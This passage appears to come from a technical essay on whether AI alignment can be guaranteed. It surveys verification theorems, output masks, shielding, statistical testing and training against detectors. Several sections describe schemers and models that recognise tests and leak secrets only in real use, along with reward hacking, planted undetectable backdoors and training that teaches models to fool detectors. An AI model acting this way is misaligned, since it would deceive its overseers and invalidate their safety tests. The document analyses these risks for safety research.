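- Training for capability supposedly works against safety in general. The two did conflict in the factory, but one more training example removed the conflict.
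- For any list of alignment techniques, there is supposedly a policy that none of them can fix. Yao defines a technique as any algorithm that turns one policy into another. An algorithm that discards its input and returns an assistant that answers everything with a blank line fixes every policy, if blank lines count as safe.

### Training as upbringing

Another objection to both arguments is that training is path-dependent, meaning that what a model learns early affects what it learns later. The counting argument ignores this and treats training as a draw from all the goals that fit. Some critics compare training to bringing up a child. Parents encourage good habits early, and a child who has acquired them may go on to avoid things that would undermine them, such as hard drugs. Parents do this without making sure that every reward in childhood would still be safe if a genius pursued it without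 limit. Similarly, a model might acquire honest habits before it is capable of scheming, and those habits could influence its later development.

Carlsmith notes that early training probably points a model roughly towards the intended goal, because at that stage the model can't earn high reward by scheming. If the model has formed many habits that roughly serve that goal, turning it into a schemer might then take more changes than improving those habits.

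The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, however. Parents pass on their genes and usually raise children in surroundings like their own, and children learn a great deal by imitation without anyone trying to teach them. So even though many children come to share their parents' values, this doesn't show that parents understand how to instil them. AI developers have much more control over the rewards and the data, but they can't rely on a shared human nature to supply what training leaves out.

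Path dependence can also preserve undesirable traits, as when the two-weight CoinRun model kept the weight it first learned for the end of the level. Whether early training helps depends on what it teaches and on whether later training overwrites it. Carlsmith's brick-stacking example also applies here because continued training could remove an honest goal as easily as a scheming one.

### What rarity leaves to prove

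The rarity of aligned goals alone can't show that training will fail, but something has to offset it. If misaligned goals that fit are $2^{100}$ times as numerous as aligned ones, an aligned result is more likely than not only if something favours each aligned goal by at least that factor on average. Carlsmith points out that this could take few updates, because 100 that each eliminate half of the remaining misaligned goals would be enough.

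But those updates have to affect the two kinds of goal differently. An addition problem eliminates nearly all the remaining lookup tables but no schemer that answers correctly. To separate schemers from honest models, a developer needs situations in which a schemer would behave differently, or training that penalizes its extra reasoning. Carlsmith suggests searching for bad long-term goals before a model understands that it is in training, putting models under time pressure, and making them plan in text that people can read.

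Ordinary training may already favour honest models. Belrose and Pope expect it to, partly because networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. This reason is plausible, but a model that follows any rule with sharp exceptions has to do something similar, and Belrose and Pope don't measure how strong the bias would be in a model capable of scheming. Neither their 0.1% nor Carlsmith's 25% comes from such a measurement. A developer who wants to promise an aligned system has to show that the bias of a particular training procedure favours aligned policies strongly enough to make up for how rare those policies are.

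## Proving that a trained system meets its specification

A developer who can't show in advance that training favours aligned policies can still train a system and then try to prove that it meets the specification. A proof covers every input the specification applies to, including ones nobody would think to test. A verifier is a program that decides whether a given system complies. It is sound if it never passes a misaligned system, and complete if it never rejects an aligned one. Several theorems limit what verifiers can do, but most concern verifiers that must work for every possible system, whereas a developer has just one to check.

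### Rice's theorem

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends this result to all non-trivial semantic properties of programs. For any such property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. A property is semantic if it depends only on how a program responds to each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

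Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI. They assume that the specification is given as a program $J$, the judge, which returns 1 if output $o$ is acceptable for input $i$ and 0 otherwise. A system $M$ is aligned if $J(i, M(i)) = 1$ for every $i$. This property is semantic, and it is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one doesn't.

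The proof shows that a perfect verifier would solve the halting problem. For any program $Q$ and input $q$, we can write an assistant that responds to every message by running $Q$ on $q$, ignoring the result, and then giving an acceptable answer. If $Q$ stops, the assistant always answers acceptably and is aligned. If $Q$ runs forever, the assistant never answers and isn't aligned. A verifier that could tell whether the assistant is aligned could therefore be used to tell whether $Q$ stops on $q$. No program can do that for every $Q$ and $q$, so a perfect verifier can't exist.

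This version of the proof, like the one in Melo and colleagues, counts a system that never answers as misaligned. Such a system complies with the specification "never reveal the key", so for that specification the proof instead has the assistant print the key once $Q$ stops. The assistant is then aligned exactly when $Q$ runs forever, so a verifier could again be used to solve the halting problem.

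Melo and colleagues also describe a program designed to defeat the verifier. It obtains a copy of its own code and runs the verifier on it. If the verdict is "aligned", the program gives an unacceptable output for at least one input, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it behaves well, so the verifier is wrong in either case.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. A program that prints a blank line and stops never reveals the key, and anyone who reads its code can confirm this.

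Some individual programs are safe but cannot be proved safe from a given set of axioms. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For example, a hypothetical assistant could search through everything the axioms prove and print the key only if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, it never prints the key. But Gödel showed that such axioms can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the assistant is safe either. Nobody would deploy this assistant, however, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the safety of ordinary systems is unprovable in the same way.

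The halting problem also requires programs that might run forever. Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation and always stops. If its input has $L$ bits, a verifier can run it on all $2^L$ inputs and apply the judge to each output. The question is then decidable, though the check may take far too long. Ten characters of ordinary text take up 80 bits, which allows about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ inputs. Checking them all at a billion inputs per second would take about 38 million years. Melo and colleagues treat $2^{80}$ possibilities as roughly tractable and contrast them with $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$, a number with 301,030 digits.

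They also argue that checking a finite computer takes a much larger one, which takes a still larger one to check. But the main difficulty is time. A verifier can find out whether a deterministic machine with $M$ bits of memory ever stops on a given input by simulating it and counting the steps. If the machine is still running after $2^M$ steps, it must have repeated a state, so it will never stop. The counter needs only about $M$ extra bits, so the verifier needs only about twice as much memory as the machine, but the simulation may take $2^M$ steps.

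### The cost of verifying bounded networks

A better verifier might avoid trying every input in some cases, but probably not in all. Großmann reports that Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a fast check can confirm a proposed solution. Here the solution is an input on which the network violates its specification, and running the network on that input confirms the violation. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and probably no method solves every case of them quickly.

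Verification is this hard because a ReLU network can evaluate logical formulas. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$1 - \max(z - x - y,\, 0)$$

is 1 when "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$" is true and 0 when it is false. One neuron handles each such condition, and one more can check that all the conditions hold. Asking whether the network can ever output 1 is then the same as asking whether some assignment of zeros and ones satisfies all the conditions, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

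Yao proves a matching result in *The Alignment Trap*. The proof turns a logical formula with $m$ variables into a policy that is safe on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all $2^m$ inputs. Deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as an NP-complete problem with "yes" and "no" exchanged.

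Yao claims that verification stays this hard when the specification allows a small share of errors, such as one in a billion. But the proof covers only tolerances below $2^{-m}$, which is less than one bad input among the $2^m$, so the policy still has to be perfect. The proof therefore covers a tolerance of one in a billion only if $m$ is at most 29, and an ordinary computer can try all 537 million inputs of 29 bits. Deciding exactly whether the error rate exceeds a larger tolerance may still be very hard, because it can require counting the bad inputs. A developer who accepts a small chance of a wrong verdict can instead estimate the rate by sampling.

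Checking transformers that take texts of any length as input requires far more computation in the worst case. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers with unique hard attention, a simplified design in which each attention operation copies information from a single position in the text instead of blending information from many. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can take an amount of memory exponential in the size of the transformer. Under standard assumptions, the time needed is doubly exponential. For a safety check, "accepts" could mean "reveals the key".

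The difficulty arises because a small transformer can count very far. One transformer in the paper accepts only texts that list the numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a letter and a separator after each. The shortest such text has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols. Each extra binary digit doubles the number of blocks. With a more complex encoding, a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with $N$ can count to $2^{2^N}$. For $N = 10$, that number has 309 digits. Such a transformer could behave well on every text of practical length and fail only on a far longer one.

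The same work shows that these transformers are too limited for Rice's theorem to apply. Bergsträßer and colleagues translate any of them into a formula of linear temporal logic at most exponentially larger than the transformer, and algorithms exist for checking such formulas. A limit on input length makes the problem easier still. If an assistant accepts at most 1,000 tokens, any failure is a text of at most that length, and one run of the model can confirm it, so the search for a failure is back in NP.

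Großmann stresses that these are worst-case results, which don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. Rice's theorem also has no counterpart for bounded networks. For example, answering an empty message with a blank line is a non-trivial property, but a single run shows whether a network has it. One test was also enough to verify how the factory's threshold unit behaves with the stop on.

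### Splitting into cases and bounding outputs

Exact verifiers exploit the fact that a ReLU neuron has only two modes: it passes its input on or outputs zero. Once the mode of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is linear, and standard methods can find its largest output. Bollig's first network, which computes

$$\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + \max(x_2, 0) - \max(-x_2, 0),$$

has three such neurons and so at most eight combinations of modes. Suppose the specification is that the output never exceeds 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. Since $x_2$ isn't negative, only the first neuron's mode is in doubt. If it passes its input on, the output is $x_1$, and if it doesn't, the output is $x_2$. Neither can exceed 1, so the network complies.

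Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, so the number of combinations doubles with every neuron. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, which have about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. Verification can succeed at this size because a solver can rule out most combinations in large groups, but the solver's worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

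A faster approach computes bounds layer by layer. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the first two neurons each output at most 1 and the third outputs exactly 0, so the network outputs at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification. The calculation allows the first two neurons to output 1 at the same time, although the first does so only when $x_2$ is 0 and the second only when $x_2$ is 1.

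Splitting the range of $x_2$ into smaller pieces tightens the bound. The bound on each piece is 1.5 with two halves and $1 + 1/k$ with $k$ equal pieces. A developer who needs only a limit of 1.01 can therefore prove it with 100 pieces. The network obeys the exact limit of 1, but no finite number of pieces proves it, so this verifier, though sound, is not complete.

Research on verifying transformers is thinner. Bollig remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that researchers have so far addressed it only "sparingly".

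### Sound, complete and fast

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A verifier is tractable if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Any two of the properties are possible together. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can be very slow, bound-based tools are sound and fast but incomplete, and a program that always answers "aligned" is complete and fast but unsound.

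Agarwal bases the semantic barrier on two theorems. The first shows that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the second, Rice's theorem, covers architectures that can run any program. Agarwal applies only the first to deployed language models, because they have finite precision and a limited context. Assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, the first theorem alone proves that no verifier has all three properties for ReLU networks.

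The other theorem, the statistical barrier, is supposed to hold even without that assumption. A fast verifier can query a system on only finitely many inputs. Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned one give the same answers on the whole set. The verifier can't distinguish the two, so if it is sound, it must reject both.

The last step holds only if the verifier sees nothing except the system's answers, but Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself. In the paper's example, a system takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if $x > \theta$ and 0 otherwise. It is aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Agarwal compares $\theta = 0.04$ with $\theta = 0.06$, which give different outputs only when $x$ is above 0.04 and at most 0.06. A verifier that sees only answers can't distinguish the two systems unless it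 queries that range. But a verifier that reads $\theta$ can determine whether the system is aligned by comparing $\theta$ with 0.05.

A verifier that can't read $\theta$ still needs only one query in nearly all cases. At $x = 0.05$ the system outputs 1 if $\theta$ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so this output gives the right verdict unless $\theta$ is exactly 0.05. Agarwal's illustration uses nine queries, at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, none of which is near the boundary. A related result is that a sound verifier with $n$ queries must wrongly reject aligned systems over an interval of length at least $1/(2(n+1))$. In the proof, the boundary is chosen after the queries are fixed, whereas a real developer knows the specification before testing begins.

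Agarwal maintains that the statistical barrier would remain even if NP-complete problems were easy to solve. In that case, however, a verifier could analyse a ReLU network's weights to decide quickly whether the network breaks a linear specification anywhere in a bounded region, without querying it on every input. The barrier therefore limits black-box testing but not the inspection of parameters.

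The conclusion still holds for ReLU networks because of the first theorem. It implies that a sound verifier will reject some aligned networks or take too long to check them, but the developer can discard those networks and train others. A guarantee needs only one useful system that passes, so it requires neither a complete verifier nor a training procedure that can reach every aligned policy.

A developer can also train networks to be easy to verify by including the verifier's bound in the loss. For the factory's controller with positive button weights, the largest weighted sum with the stop pressed is

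$$w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + b.$$

Training on the normal week left this sum positive because the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_3$ was zero. A penalty on positive values of the sum makes that gradient nonzero, so training lowers $w_3$. The developer needs to know the specification but doesn't have to guess which input will violate it.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita claims that limits on verification apply even to finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can check any one fixed, finite system, though this may take an enormous amount of computation, and argues from Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. The theorem is that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. But a developer usually deploys a system on known hardware, and a proof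 about a program also covers any machine that runs the program correctly.

The more important claim concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Let $\Phi$ be a computable rule that turns each version of a program into the next. If $\Phi$ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the update preserves safety". Gumbau Mezquita infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

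This inference goes too far, because a method that fails for some programs may still work for a particular series of versions. The developer can also choose an update rule under which the system may install a new version only if it comes with a proof of safety that a sound checker accepts, and no version can alter the checker or the rule. If the first version is safe, so is every later one, however often the behaviour changes. The theorem doesn't apply, because the rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code, in which programs come with such proofs, and regards it as a sacrifice of generality. The system must indeed forgo every improvement that it can't prove safe.

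Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one advanced AI to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general. That would be true if the supervisor had to determine on its own whether the system is safe. But a small program can check proofs that the system supplies, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

Großmann is more moderate. He argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions of use, but accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

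### Building compliance in

A developer can aim for containment, designing the system so that every possible training result meets the specification, instead of verifying the result afterwards. Melo and colleagues recommend starting with a finite set of models proved to have a property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. Any system built this way also has the property, whatever its size. For example, a single layer of a network always finishes its computation, and so does any finite stack of layers.

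Most properties are harder to preserve than this one when parts are combined. For example, if one assistant prints only the first half of a key and another prints only the second half, neither reveals the whole key, but a system that joins their answers does. For each property, the developer has to prove which ways of combining parts preserve it. The resulting system can do only what those parts and combinations allow, and the guarantee depends on the proofs being correct and the hardware running the program as written.

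Melo and colleagues also propose an output mask, which works with any model that always stops. The mask runs the judge on each output before anyone sees it, and replaces any output the judge rejects with a fixed one that the judge is known to accept. For the website assistant, a mask could search each reply for the database key and replace any reply containing it with a blank line. Unlike the language model alone, the mask can reduce the chance of printing the key to exactly zero, because it acts after the model has chosen its tokens.

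The mask guarantees only what the judge checks. A simple search for the key would miss a reply that spells it backwards. A stricter judge that blocks every reply containing a digit would prevent more leaks of a numerical key, but the assistant could no longer quote prices. For less precise conditions, such as "give no harmful advice", writing the judge may be the hardest part of the task. Melo and colleagues note that existing filters, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, work similarly but learn their judgements from data and so offer no proof. The judge must also be fast enough to run on every reply. Großmann cites work by Ball and colleagues (2026) that identifies settings in which filtering outputs is computationally intractable.

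Agents raise a further problem because they act repeatedly. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent can loop forever even if the model it runs always stops, and that a judge defined for one output may not cover the loop. An agent could also reveal the key one character at a time, in replies that each look harmless, so the judge has to check the whole history. A counter that shuts the agent down after a fixed number of steps ensures that the loop ends.

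Melo and colleagues suggest a time penalty as another way to make an agent stop. The agent's utility would be

$$U(t, s) = R(s) - \alpha e^{\beta t},$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and the cost of running grows exponentially with time $t$. They describe this as a mathematical guarantee of halting. It guarantees halting only if the agent really maximises $U$, which is exactly what training may fail to produce. The counter works whatever the agent has learned.

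### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a program that blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state. Unlike the simplest masks, it looks ahead. Suppose a cart can change its speed by one square per step and is moving at four squares per step, with eight free squares between it and a wall. A mask that checks only the next position would let the cart speed up to five, because it wouldn't hit the wall on that step. But the cart would then have three squares left and need ten to stop. Staying at four would leave four squares when it needs six. The shield permits only braking to three, which leaves five squares when the cart needs three.

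With the shield in place, no policy that training returns can make the cart hit the wall, provided the cart starts where it can still stop. The developer has to specify the unsafe states and supply a model of what each action does. If ice makes the brakes work only every other step and the model doesn't account for this, the calculation is wrong and the guarantee fails. A more cautious model could allow for ice, but it would slow the cart down unnecessarily on a dry track. Gumbau Mezquita lists shielding among the "mandatory structural sacrifices" that certified safety requires. Whether the sacrifice matters depends on the task, and it matters little for the cart, which has little need to hit walls.

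### Probably approximately aligned policies

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) studies how accurate a model of the world must be for a guarantee of this kind. Its agent makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates. Each person assigns every possible state of the society a utility between a fixed minimum and maximum, and a formula combines these utilities into social welfare. The value of a policy is the expected total welfare it produces, with later welfare discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. A policy is *probably approximately aligned* if, from any given state, its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

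They prove that a computable policy of this kind exists if the developer has a sufficiently accurate world model. Let $p$ give the true probabilities of the next state after each action, and $\hat{p}$ the model's predictions. The condition is that, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat{p}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) < \frac{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^4}{8\,\Delta W^2},$$

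where $\Delta W$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible total welfare, and the bound must hold with some room to spare.

This condition is extremely demanding. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% of $\Delta W$ and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the right side is $1.25 \times 10^{-9}$. For an event whose true probability is 50%, the model's probability would have to be between about 49.9975% and 50.0025%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which gives the distant future more weight, the permitted error in that probability is a hundred times smaller.

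The policy in the proof simulates possible futures with the world model, has a sample of people rate the simulated states, and picks the action with the best estimated result. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call it computable because the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of possible states, but that amount is still prohibitive. For the same $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, their theorem requires looking at least 86 steps ahead. Even with a perfect world model, choosing once between two actions would require more than $10^{1000}$ simulated outcomes. They acknowledge that the policy needs a lot of computation for small $\varepsilon$ and don't expect it to become a primary tool for social decisions.

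They therefore propose a weaker guarantee that can apply to any existing policy, including one built on a language model. The policy may take only actions whose estimated value exceeds a threshold. The threshold is high enough to ensure, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, that such an action leads on average to states from which some policy can still achieve acceptable welfare. The restricted policy needn't be close to the best one.

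The threshold includes an allowance for errors in the world model, so a less accurate model permits fewer actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula rules out every action once the model's worst error is about 4.5 percentage points on an event with a 50% probability, even if the developer asks for the lowest possible level of welfare. The developer can't measure the model's error exactly without knowing the true probabilities, so they have to use a cautious estimate. The guarantee also assumes that people's preferences stay fixed and that they can judge entire states of society.

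When no action passes, the agent stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer show that the society can then probably still reach acceptable welfare. But an agent that never acts also meets the definition of a safe policy, and people who depend on it to pay out pensions would get nothing.

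## What testing can establish about a trained system

When a developer can't obtain a proof, they can still run the system on many inputs and look for failures. This works for a network of any size and doesn't require access to its parameters. But a test covers only the inputs tried. How much it shows about other inputs depends on how the developer chose the tested ones and how they obtained the system.

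### No failures in n tests

Suppose a system fails on a share $p$ of the inputs it receives in use, and the developer tests it on $n$ inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. The probability of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn},$$

which is about 5% when $pn = 3$. If the true failure rate were above $3/n$, a clean result would therefore happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call $3/n$ a 95% upper limit on the rate.

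If the website assistant answers 300,000 test messages without revealing its key, the limit is one leak in 100,000 messages. At that rate, a billion customer messages would still produce about 10,000 leaks. To lower the limit to one expected leak in those billion messages, the developer would need three billion clean tests, or three for every customer message. Großmann argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough, since even a tiny failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses.

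If one of the tests fails, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$. A developer who finds a leak, trains the system to stop it and reruns the same 300,000 messages can't claim $3/n$, because the training was aimed at a message in the test.

The limit also applies only to the average. If the one message that extracts the key makes up a ten-millionth of ordinary traffic, 300,000 random tests have a 3% chance of including it. The limit doesn't cover a thief who searches for that message.

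### Systems that behave differently when tested

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Tests in English put no upper limit on the failure rate in Finnish, but a developer can correct that by sampling real traffic. A system that behaves differently because it is being tested is harder to correct for.

Suppose an assistant recognises 99% of test messages as tests and never leaks in response to them. It treats all other messages, including every real one, as real, and leaks in response to these at some fixed rate. Only 3,000 of the 300,000 tests then provide any information about that rate. The correct upper limit on the rate is one in a thousand, which allows up to a million leaks in a billion real messages. A developer who doesn't know that the assistant recognises tests would calculate a limit of one in 100,000.

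Many models can distinguish evaluations from real use to some extent. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models on conversations, some from evaluations and some from real use. Each model's score was how often it ranked a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. Twenty-four of the models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a base model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, but letting a model reason at length before answering made no reliable difference.

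Some of this ability is only sensitivity to format. On prompts that varied the format separately from the purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct dropped from 0.644 to 0.491, which is about chance. The sampling limit applies regardless of why a model behaves differently. If a model is careful only when a question looks like a benchmark item, its benchmark results don't represent ordinary use, even if it has no concept of a test.

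The evidence that models act on such cues is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Both statements lowered compliance, so these averages don't show that the models behave better in tests than in use.

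Other work provides more direct evidence. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested also refused more and got higher safety scores. It also cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often the model complied with harmful requests. Großmann, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on texts describing how evaluations work, and the models then refused more harmful prompts on safety benchmarks.

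These findings don't give developers a single correction to apply to test results. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that remarks about being tested fall into types with different effects on behaviour, so their overall frequency is a poor guide. In the study by Nayan and colleagues, only one of 15 correlations between measures of awareness was statistically significant.

A developer can reduce the chance that a system recognizes a test by using copies of real conversations, which contain few signs of one. This is harder with agents, because giving an agent a real bank account to test whether it steals would risk theft.

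### Testing against a population of requirements

A general-purpose system has to meet many requirements, and a developer trains and tests on only some of them. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose treating requirements statistically, much as ordinary testing treats inputs. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, is named after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard theory of when success on sampled examples extends to new ones.

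In this framework, a requirement consists of a loss between 0 and 1, a distribution of situations, and a threshold that the average loss must not exceed. For a self-driving car, one requirement could be to come to a full stop at stop signs. Another could limit collisions over a distribution that contains only hazardous situations. Because each requirement has its own threshold, better driving on empty roads can't compensate for hitting pedestrians.

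Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the distribution of all relevant requirements, and $\mathcal{T}_{tr}$ the collection used in training. For requirement $t$, let $r_t$ be the system's average loss and $\tau_t$ the threshold. The risk under a distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ is the average squared violation,

$$R(\mathcal{Q}) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{Q}}\big[\max(r_t - \tau_t,\, 0)^2\big],$$

and the misalignment gap is

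$$G = R(\mathcal{T}) - R(\mathcal{T}_{tr}).$$

A large positive gap means that success on the training requirements overstates how well the system meets requirements in general. A small gap is reassuring only if the training risk is also small, because a system that violates every requirement equally has a gap of zero.

To estimate the gap, the developer draws $N$ fresh requirements from $\mathcal{T}$ and tests the finished system on $k$ new examples of each. The developer then does the same with $N$ random draws from the training requirements, again using new examples, and subtracts the second average from the first. The first validation theorem states that the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true gap, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

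$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} \right\rceil \quad \text{and} \quad k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this means 3,506 fresh requirements and 10 examples of each. The total is 70,120 examples, including those from training requirements.

The proof limits two errors in each average. Sampling 3,506 requirements instead of using them all causes an error of at most 0.025, except with small probability. Judging each requirement by 10 examples adds at most another 0.025. For instance, a system that fails half the time exactly meets a threshold of one half, but it will often fail more than five of ten examples, so its measured squared violation averages 0.0125 instead of zero.

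An error of 0.1 can allow large violations, because the violations are squared. Suppose a system meets all its training requirements but gives wrong answers 31% of the time on every other requirement, where the limit is 1%. If the training requirements are a negligible share of $\mathcal{T}$, the gap is about $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so the estimate could be zero and still be within the error. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 raises the total to about 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method that needs fewer examples because it examines most requirements briefly and only a few in depth. The number of examples then grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^3$, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

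They also offer a simpler pass-or-fail test. If a system passes on 600 fresh requirements with 35 examples each, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that it violates at most 1% of requirements by more than 0.1. The $3/n$ limit applies again, but with twice as many tests, because each one may miss up to half of such violations.

The margin of 0.1 makes this test useless for strict requirements. If an assistant may leak a key in at most 0.1% of conversations, one that leaks in 10% of them exceeds the limit by 9.9 percentage points, which is still within the margin. With a margin of 0.001, the developer would need about 347,000 examples for each requirement.

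All these results depend on the chosen distribution of requirements, and the theorems don't establish whether that distribution is faithful. Thousands of near-identical requirements about politeness could leave little weight for one about an emergency stop. If the emergency stop has a weight of one in 10,000, a sample of 3,506 requirements has about a 30% chance of including it. Even a complete violation would add at most 0.0001 to the average, so a small estimated gap doesn't bound the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI agent propose requirements, but they warn that it may have the same blind spots as the system it is meant to test.

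They also describe a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to unmet requirements and returns a random mixture of the resulting models. The mixture provably satisfies every training requirement on average. But the proof assumes that ordinary training can make good progress under any weighting, and that some policy meets almost every requirement by a margin. It therefore assumes much of what a developer would want to know about whether a suitable policy exists. They leave open when success extends to unseen requirements.

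### Rare states and targeted tests

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, is more pessimistic about sampling. When the number $D$ of possible task states is large, a finite number of samples systematically under-covers rare states with high losses. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its developer didn't intend, is "globally inevitable".

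*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), an earlier version of Nayebi's paper, notes that the number of states is often exponential in the length of the input. For example, a million tests cover less than a millionth of the possible 40-bit inputs.

However, a system doesn't necessarily fail in untested states. The addition network, for example, had not been trained on most of the sums it got right. Gaps in coverage lead to failures only if the system generalises badly to them, which depends on the training procedure's inductive bias.

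Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the parts of the task where failures would be most serious, instead of spreading it evenly. Suppose one message in 10,000 asks about passwords or keys. About 30 of 300,000 random tests will involve such messages, and even if all 30 pass, the failure rate for these messages could still be about 10%. A billion uses would include 100,000 of these messages, so 10,000 could go wrong. If the developer uses 100,000 of the tests on these messages and all pass, the number that could go wrong falls to three. The other 200,000 tests give a slightly weaker limit for everything else.

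Like adding training examples, this helps only with dangers the developer can anticipate, so it offers much less protection against an unknown trigger in a message about gardening.

### How likely a passing system is to be aligned

The chance that a system that passes is aligned depends partly on how often training produces aligned systems, so a 95% limit doesn't mean that this chance is 95%.

Let $q$ be the probability that a run of the recipe returns an aligned policy. Suppose aligned systems always pass the test and misaligned ones pass with probability $b$. Over many runs, a share $q$ of the systems are aligned and pass, and a share $b(1-q)$ are misaligned and pass. The probability that a passing system is aligned is therefore

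$$\frac{q}{q + b(1-q)}.$$

With $q = 0.1$ and $b = 0.01$, this is about 92%. With the same test and $q = 0.001$, it is about 9%, because roughly ten misaligned systems pass for every aligned one. To get back to 92%, the developer would need a test that only about one in 11,000 misaligned systems would pass.

If no recipe can produce an aligned policy, $q$ is zero and every system that passes is misaligned, however good the test. A sound verifier makes $b$ zero, so every system that passes it is aligned, however rare aligned systems are. Ordinary tests are not sound verifiers, so a developer has to estimate both $q$ and $b$.

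A test's sensitivity, $1-b$, is the share of misaligned systems it catches. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post, points out that a 97% pass rate means something very different at 60% sensitivity than at 99%. With $q = 0.1$, a system that passes the test with 60% sensitivity is only 22% likely to be aligned.

$b$ is an average over the misaligned systems that training might return, and the values for individual systems can differ greatly. Given 10,000 random tests, a system that fails once in a thousand uses has about a one in 22,000 chance of passing them all, while one that fails once in a million uses has about a 99% chance. A system that recognises every test and behaves well during it always passes. A developer can train misaligned systems on purpose and see how many the tests detect, but systems that become misaligned by accident may be harder to detect. Cryptographers have shown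 that, under standard assumptions, someone who controls training can plant behaviours that no efficient test can find.

### Training against the test

A developer with a good test may want to add it to the loss, so that training penalises systems that fail it. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that this is likely to ruin the test. In his example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned system. The test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards every system that fails and tries another idea, the first to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned.

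MacDermott then assumes that every misaligned system that fails the test has parameters very close to those of a misaligned system that passes. Training against the test will probably just move the system from the first to the second. $b$ then rises to nearly 1 while $q$ stays at 10%, so a pass provides almost no evidence.

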